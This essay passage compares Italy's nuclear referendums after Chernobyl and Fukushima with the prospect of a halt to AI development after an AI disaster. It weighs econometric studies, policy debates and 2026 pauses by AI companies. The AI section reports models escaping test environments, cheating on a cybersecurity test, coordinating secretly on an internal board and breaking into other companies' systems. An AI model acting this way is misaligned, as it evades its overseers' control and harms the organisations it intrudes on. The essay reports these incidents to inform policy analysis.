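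This history complicates both the political explanation and the simple one. Koopmans and Duyvendak assume that most governments would have carried out roughly what they planned in the 1970s if protesters had not stopped them, except in Britain, where many of the delays came from inside the industry. Italy looks partly like Britain, because money problems and weak institutions held Enel back before local protest did. Italy had planned a nuclear share of 43% but had reached less than 5%, so it had missed almost nine tenths of its target before the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

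### What the statistics add

The economist Csereklyei used data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 to test whether they started building less nuclear capacity after three accidents. The 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland and the one at Three Mile Island had no negative effect worldwide, although Three Mile Island had a large one in the United States. Chernobyl reduced building worldwide. Csereklyei estimates that without it, countries would have started 82% more capacity a year during the affected period, but the estimated effect is about a third smaller in a model that includes a general downward trend.

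The method also makes effects easier to find, because Csereklyei let the length of each accident's impact vary by country and chose the length that fitted best. The journal version, *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014), reaches the same conclusions about the three accidents.

For Italy itself, the estimated effect of Chernobyl is close to zero and far from statistically significant. This does not show that Chernobyl had no effect there, because the data cover only construction starts, and Italy began only two commercial projects in the period, Caorso and Montalto. The data exclude decisions to close a working plant or abandon a half-built one.

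In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) looked instead at the number of reactors operating in 34 countries. After Chernobyl, annual growth in that number fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country, depending on the model. The fall was larger in the 15 democracies, including Italy, at 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year, compared with zero to 0.3 in the other countries.

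Reactors take years to build, so a halt in approvals cannot immediately reduce the number in operation. Construction starts had already fallen sharply from 1977, according to Csereklyei, so fewer reactors would have opened in the late 1980s even without an accident. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the same research, points to longer construction delays in democracies, which could have affected the number in operation sooner.

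Makarin and colleagues argue that fossil-fuel interests used the public's fear. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies increased their campaign donations after Chernobyl relative to other firms, and politicians voted against nuclear power more often when they received more of this money. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches.

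This is good evidence that organised interests can make use of an accident, but none of it comes from Italy. In the 2023 version, the slowdown was larger in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves, a group that does not obviously include Italy, which depends on imported energy.

The 2024 draft also estimates that the slowdown caused the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution. It reaches this figure by assuming that Chernobyl prevented 389 reactors over 38 years, more than the 363 in the world in 1985. The economists warn against taking the number literally, and they could not put a value on the meltdowns that having fewer reactors may have prevented.

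Comparisons like these can show that reactor building slowed more than earlier trends would predict, and that an explanation that seems to work for one country fails elsewhere, but they can't show what Italy would have done without the accident. The averages depend heavily on the United States, France and Britain, which had well over half of the democracies' reactors in 1985. No other country in the comparison had both a tiny nuclear industry and a right for citizens to force a repeal vote.

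### Was the 2011 vote about Berlusconi?

Berlusconi was a defendant, so the question about ministers' trials gave his opponents an obvious reason to vote. Once at the polling station, they could easily vote Yes on every question. Gerlini describes the outcome as strong opposition to all of Berlusconi's proposals.

Even so, hostility to Berlusconi can't be the whole explanation. The Sardinian vote a month earlier was about nuclear power alone, yet it had a higher turnout than the national referendum. The 2010 survey also found a majority against nuclear power before both Fukushima and the campaign.

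Berlusconi probably mattered most for turnout. Official turnout was 54.79%, so the referendum would have failed if about one voter in eleven had stayed at home. Fukushima could easily have brought out that many people, and so could the question about the trials or the two about water. The referendum quite possibly needed all of them to pass.

### Italy without the accidents

Hardenberg holds that only fear of the radioactive cloud created the momentum for the 1987 referendum, while Gerlini stresses how much had changed before it. Both can be right, because Hardenberg is explaining the vote and Gerlini is explaining the decline of the nuclear programme. The timing supports Hardenberg on the vote, since campaigners who had wanted a referendum for years began the successful one within two weeks of the Chernobyl explosion.

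Without Chernobyl, Italy would most likely have kept Caorso and Trino running and finished Montalto. Together with Latina, these plants would have given it about 3,200 MW, two and a half times its capacity in 1986 but far short of 20 large stations. Italy would still have lacked sites for any more plants.

Other countries rejected nuclear power without having had a nuclear accident at home. Austrians voted in 1978, before Three Mile Island, not to open a finished plant. Denmark's parliament decided against nuclear power without a referendum.

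The 2011 case is different because opponents had already secured their referendum before Fukushima. Without the accident, Berlusconi would have had an active nuclear programme to defend, and turnout might well have fallen short of the quorum, as it had in the other referendums since 1995.

But Italy would not necessarily have built any reactors if the referendum had failed. Enel also had a share in the EPR that EDF was building at Flamanville in Normandy, the same design it wanted for Italy. Enel left that project in 2012 after its costs rose, and the reactor did not supply the French grid until December 2024. Csereklyei puts the real cost of building nuclear plants in the United States and Europe at about $4,500 per kilowatt, up from $1,700 three decades earlier. Given these costs and the delay at Flamanville, Enel's plan to have its first Italian EPR running in 2020 looks very optimistic.

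Flamanville is imperfect evidence because the referendum had removed one of Enel's reasons for learning to build EPRs. Still, delay or cancellation seems at least as likely as four finished reactors.

### When an accident stops a technology

The Italian votes and the comparisons with other countries suggest that an accident abroad is most likely to stop a technology under these conditions:

- People believe that something similar could happen at home, and officials can't persuade them otherwise. French officials managed this after Chernobyl. The authorities in West Germany contradicted one another, with some state and local governments closing playgrounds while the federal government denied any acute danger.
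- Opponents already have an organisation and a specific target, as they did at Wackersdorf and Montalto.
- A decision is due, or opponents can force one, before the fear fades. Italians could demand a referendum, and the Dutch government had an election to face.
- Large parties are divided or afraid of losing votes. The French parties were neither, and French nuclear power continued.
- The country can give up the technology without much immediate disruption. Italy's plants supplied less than 5% of its electricity, while France depended on nuclear power for 70%.

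These conditions make a halt more likely but don't guarantee one, and stopping new projects is much easier than closing working plants. The ten-year moratorium that Swiss voters approved in 1990 covered only new plants. The Dutch abandoned their plans for more reactors but kept the two they had, although these supplied only about 5% of their electricity.

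## Could an AI incident bring about a similar halt?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the head of a leading AI company told him that governments would not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive saw this as the best case, since the alternative was a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Russell told the story at a summit in India in early 2026 (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*) and later on a podcast (quoted by Gardels in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thinks a disaster of this kind is only a matter of time (Landymore, November 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*).

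Russell's executive expects a disaster to bring regulation. An Italian-style halt would take more than that:

1. An AI system does visible harm, and people blame AI for it.
2. Their fear becomes settled opinion.
3. Organised opponents have a legal way to force a decision.
4. Leading parties change sides.
5. The resulting rule stops the development of AI and not just one use of it.
6. The stop holds.

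Judging by the AI incidents of 2026, short pauses are achievable and new safety rules may be too. A lasting national halt looks much less likely, because AI companies have far more money and customers than Enel's nuclear programme had, and they can restart much faster.

### Would people blame AI, and stay afraid?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reports that the models had been using an internal message board to help each other without OpenAI's knowledge. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Meta confirmed a similar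 break-in in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

It was not obvious what to blame for these incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta blamed a similar error by Irregular, its outside testing company. People could see these cases as AI systems attacking companies or as contractors misconfiguring tests. CPO Magazine reports a third view, that developers were publicising "AI hacking" because the first incident had attracted so much attention.

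Such disagreements are a problem for anyone counting on a warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that shows a larger danger and might prompt action against it. A comment on the online forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was reacting to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which some people found alarming and others saw as a minor bug.

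Chernobyl was hard to dismiss because everyone knew that a reactor had caused the fallout. Italians turned against their own reactors, although most had a very different design. If an AI system caused a long blackout or several deaths, that would be similarly hard to dismiss, and the public probably wouldn't care much which company's model was responsible.

The Italian record suggests that fear can bring about a halt if it lasts until a decision is made, even if it never becomes settled opinion. Italians voted eighteen months after Chernobyl and three months after Fukushima, and polls between the two votes gave mixed results on nuclear power. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, most American adults said AI was developing too fast. That opinion favours restraint, but a single poll can't show how much the summer's incidents contributed to it, and people who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily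 want to stop it.

A halt may not require a disaster. By 1999 European governments had in effect stopped approving new genetically modified crops, although no such crop had caused a disaster. Campaigners had been organising since the 1980s, and they benefited from public alarm over mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved modified crops.

### Who could force a decision?

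Italian campaigners could force a national vote by collecting signatures. Americans have no national referendum, but many can vote on local measures, and on 3 November 2026 they used them to oppose data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, and Capital B reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and no AI accident was involved.

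The closest Italian parallel to local votes on data centres is the local resistance of the 1970s, which left Enel with reactors on order and no sites for them. Data-centre votes could likewise make AI slower and more expensive to develop. But a company turned away by one town can try another town or another country, and a vote on one data centre does not limit what the company trains elsewhere.

An Italian abrogative referendum would be a poor way to halt AI, because it can only repeal laws. Nuclear plants depended on special rules for sites and licences, which voters could repeal. Companies generally need no licence to train a model, so repealing a law on AI would be more likely to remove a safeguard than to stop a project.

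The parties that changed sides in 1987 feared losing votes. In 2026 some of the clearest movement came from the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the call. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had also raised, at a staff meeting, the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. Demand had not collapsed, as OpenAI was then turning away new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan for lack of computing power.

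Later that month OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and supported four California bills, whereas Enel did nothing comparable in 1987. The bills covered independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people and safeguards against biological threats.

Support from companies makes regulation easier to pass, but it also gives them a say in what the rules require. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) recommends taking Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

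One proposed American law comes closer to a halt. CPO Magazine describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down after an incident that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. These thresholds are far below the scale of Chernobyl. The department could also act if an AI system resisted human attempts to stop dangerous behaviour. By early December there was no sign that Congress had passed the bill.

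### Do governments learn from disasters?

The AI researcher Nate Soares doubts that governments learn enough from disasters. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he uses the Covid pandemic as a test case. The pandemic killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Soares thought a ban should have been far easier than restraining AI, because few people had any economic interest in the research. He concluded that governments that could not agree on this ban were unlikely to restrain AI.

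People replying to Soares have listed cases in which governments did act forcefully, such as after the September 11 attacks and when they worked to fix the Y2K computer bug before it caused harm. According to one reply, governments are more likely to respond when the harm is sudden, decision-makers feel personally at risk and a policy is ready. Italy in 1986 fits these conditions better than Covid does, since the Chernobyl accident was sudden, its cause was undisputed and campaigners already wanted a referendum.

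Italy's example doesn't fully answer Soares's argument, though. Italy gave up a technology it hardly relied on, and it didn't have to persuade any other country. Soares is writing about a much harder task, which may require governments to do better than they ever have. But the pessimism about AI developers looks overdone. One reply to Soares cites a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Two pauses at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that this was too low.

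### Would a rule stop development?

OpenAI first paused training of its most advanced models in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During that pause, the company also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

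These pauses stopped development directly, which none of the 1987 referendum questions did. But each was a moratorium by one company, which could lift it whenever it chose. The public also had little reason to notice. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running during the September pause, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

Jeffrey Heninger, who studies cases of technological restraint, thinks ordinary regulation could do much more. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger disputes the claim that a long halt to AI would require a global police state. The paper's main example is nuclear power in the United States. In 1973 the American government expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s. Heninger argues that regulators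 kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense, while the rest of society carried on as before.

Regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the Three Mile Island accident also sharply reduced American construction. But the example shows that a technology can stall without a referendum or a ban. Heninger also argues that rules in one leading country can slow a technology worldwide, because expertise is concentrated in a few places and does not easily move.

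Italy is a poor model here because it was a minor user of a technology that other countries led, and French reactors kept running after the Italian ones closed. If Italy halted AI development today, it would have little effect on the most advanced models. A halt in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, would matter far more. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book on Google DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the American lead on regulation.

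The supply of chips could make such a halt enforceable. Heninger points out that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of chip production, and that the computing power needed for leading models is expensive and easy to track. Governments control nuclear weapons partly through a similar bottleneck, since uranium and centrifuges are hard to get. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping advanced AI, accepts the comparison only in part. He objects, in a passage quoted in the replies to Soares, that better software could keep reducing the hardware needed, whereas a bomb will always need uranium. Heninger answers that a long pause would also slow progress in software, because money and talent would move to other industries.

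*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, finds that restraint is more common than people assume. It points out that most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered came to nothing, and that Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. People forget such cases because there is no finished technology to remind them. Maas's examples do not include Italy or civil nuclear power.

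Yet Italy's nuclear programme had most of the features that Maas associates with restraint. One state company owned all the plants, the public came to dislike them, and a new reactor earned nothing during the years it took to build. Maas considers such features weak or absent in AI. Several companies compete, and they can sell each model while they develop the next. But the poll and the data-centre votes suggest that public aversion to AI is now considerable in the United States.

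### Would the halt last?

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, doubts that anyone can hold back a technology as useful as AI for long. In *FROM THE PAGE*, an excerpt from the book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman (2025) defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage. He argues that technologies with uses across the whole economy spread by default. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out the world for almost three centuries, but both eventually stopped resisting.

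Those examples also show that "eventually" can be a very long time. Italy's two attempts to return to nuclear power fit Suleyman's view, but neither has yet produced any electricity, partly because reactors are slow and expensive to restart. A government that changes its mind must find sites, investors and trained staff, then wait years for construction. But an AI company that keeps its chips and researchers can resume as soon as the rule is lifted, as OpenAI did after eleven days.

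Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* bases a similar forecast on the printing press and the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. There were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, in a country with up to a million textile workers, and many more people gained from cheaper cloth than lost their trade. The article concedes that the lawyers, doctors and writers whom AI threatens have much more political influence than the Luddites had. But it is mainly about jobs, so it is little help in predicting how people would react to a disaster.

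Its point about beneficiaries does apply. When Italy closed its reactors, people still had electricity from gas or from France, which was just as good. More than a billion people use AI, and many would notice if it disappeared. A halt limited to new models would avoid most of the resistance from these users, because they could keep the models they had.

Investors would also resist a halt. In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Kennedy (2026) describes them buying Anthropic's shares despite Amodei's warnings about AI. The company had yet to make a net profit and had committed $1 trillion to infrastructure. Enel, by contrast, had struggled to finance even a modest nuclear programme.

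Rivalry makes a lasting halt harder still. No country gained a military advantage when Italy shut Caorso, but AI companies and governments fear that a competitor will use any pause to get ahead. Russell says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind will stop only if everyone else does. Hinton wants to slow everything down, and is unconvinced by the argument that American companies must keep going in case China gets there first. Slowing down would still require some agreement between the United States and China, whereas Italy needed no agreement with its neighbours to close its plants.

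A country that stopped alone could also keep importing the technology, as Italy does with nuclear electricity. Online AI services are even easier to import than power, unless the government blocks them. A national halt gives limited protection against accidents elsewhere, just as closing the Caorso plant did not make Soviet reactors safer.

### Could fear restrain the wrong thing?

A frightened public might demand restrictions that do little to reduce the actual danger. *Preparing for a warning shot*, another forum post, argues that an incident could make pauses and mandatory oversight politically possible, but could just as easily lead to a bad response. Governments might conclude that AI is powerful and spend more on it. They might also restrict one visible product while companies kept training more capable models. The data-centre votes were not designed to stop a model from breaking into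 a company, though they may well address voters' complaints about water and bills.

Italy's response to Chernobyl was poorly targeted in that the reactors at Caorso and Trino could not have run out of control as Chernobyl's did.

Defenders of restraint reply that even a clumsy halt gives people more time. One person who replied to Soares suggests that a warning shot might lead AI companies to slow down without any new law. This could give safety researchers a couple of extra years, which would help a lot if they are close to solving important problems. But people have to use the time, and Italy has not used it to deal with its nuclear waste. OpenAI at least tied its September pause to a task, saying it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

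The hope of learning from a disaster also assumes that the first one is survivable. After Chernobyl, Italy still had a working parliament and time to hold a vote. Yudkowsky fears that AI will produce more and more wealth as it becomes more capable, until it passes a dangerous threshold that nobody can locate in advance. In that case there might be no moderate accident to learn from, and the pressure to continue would be greatest just before the catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that some smaller failures do come first, but they don't show that such failures will always come early enough to prompt a halt.
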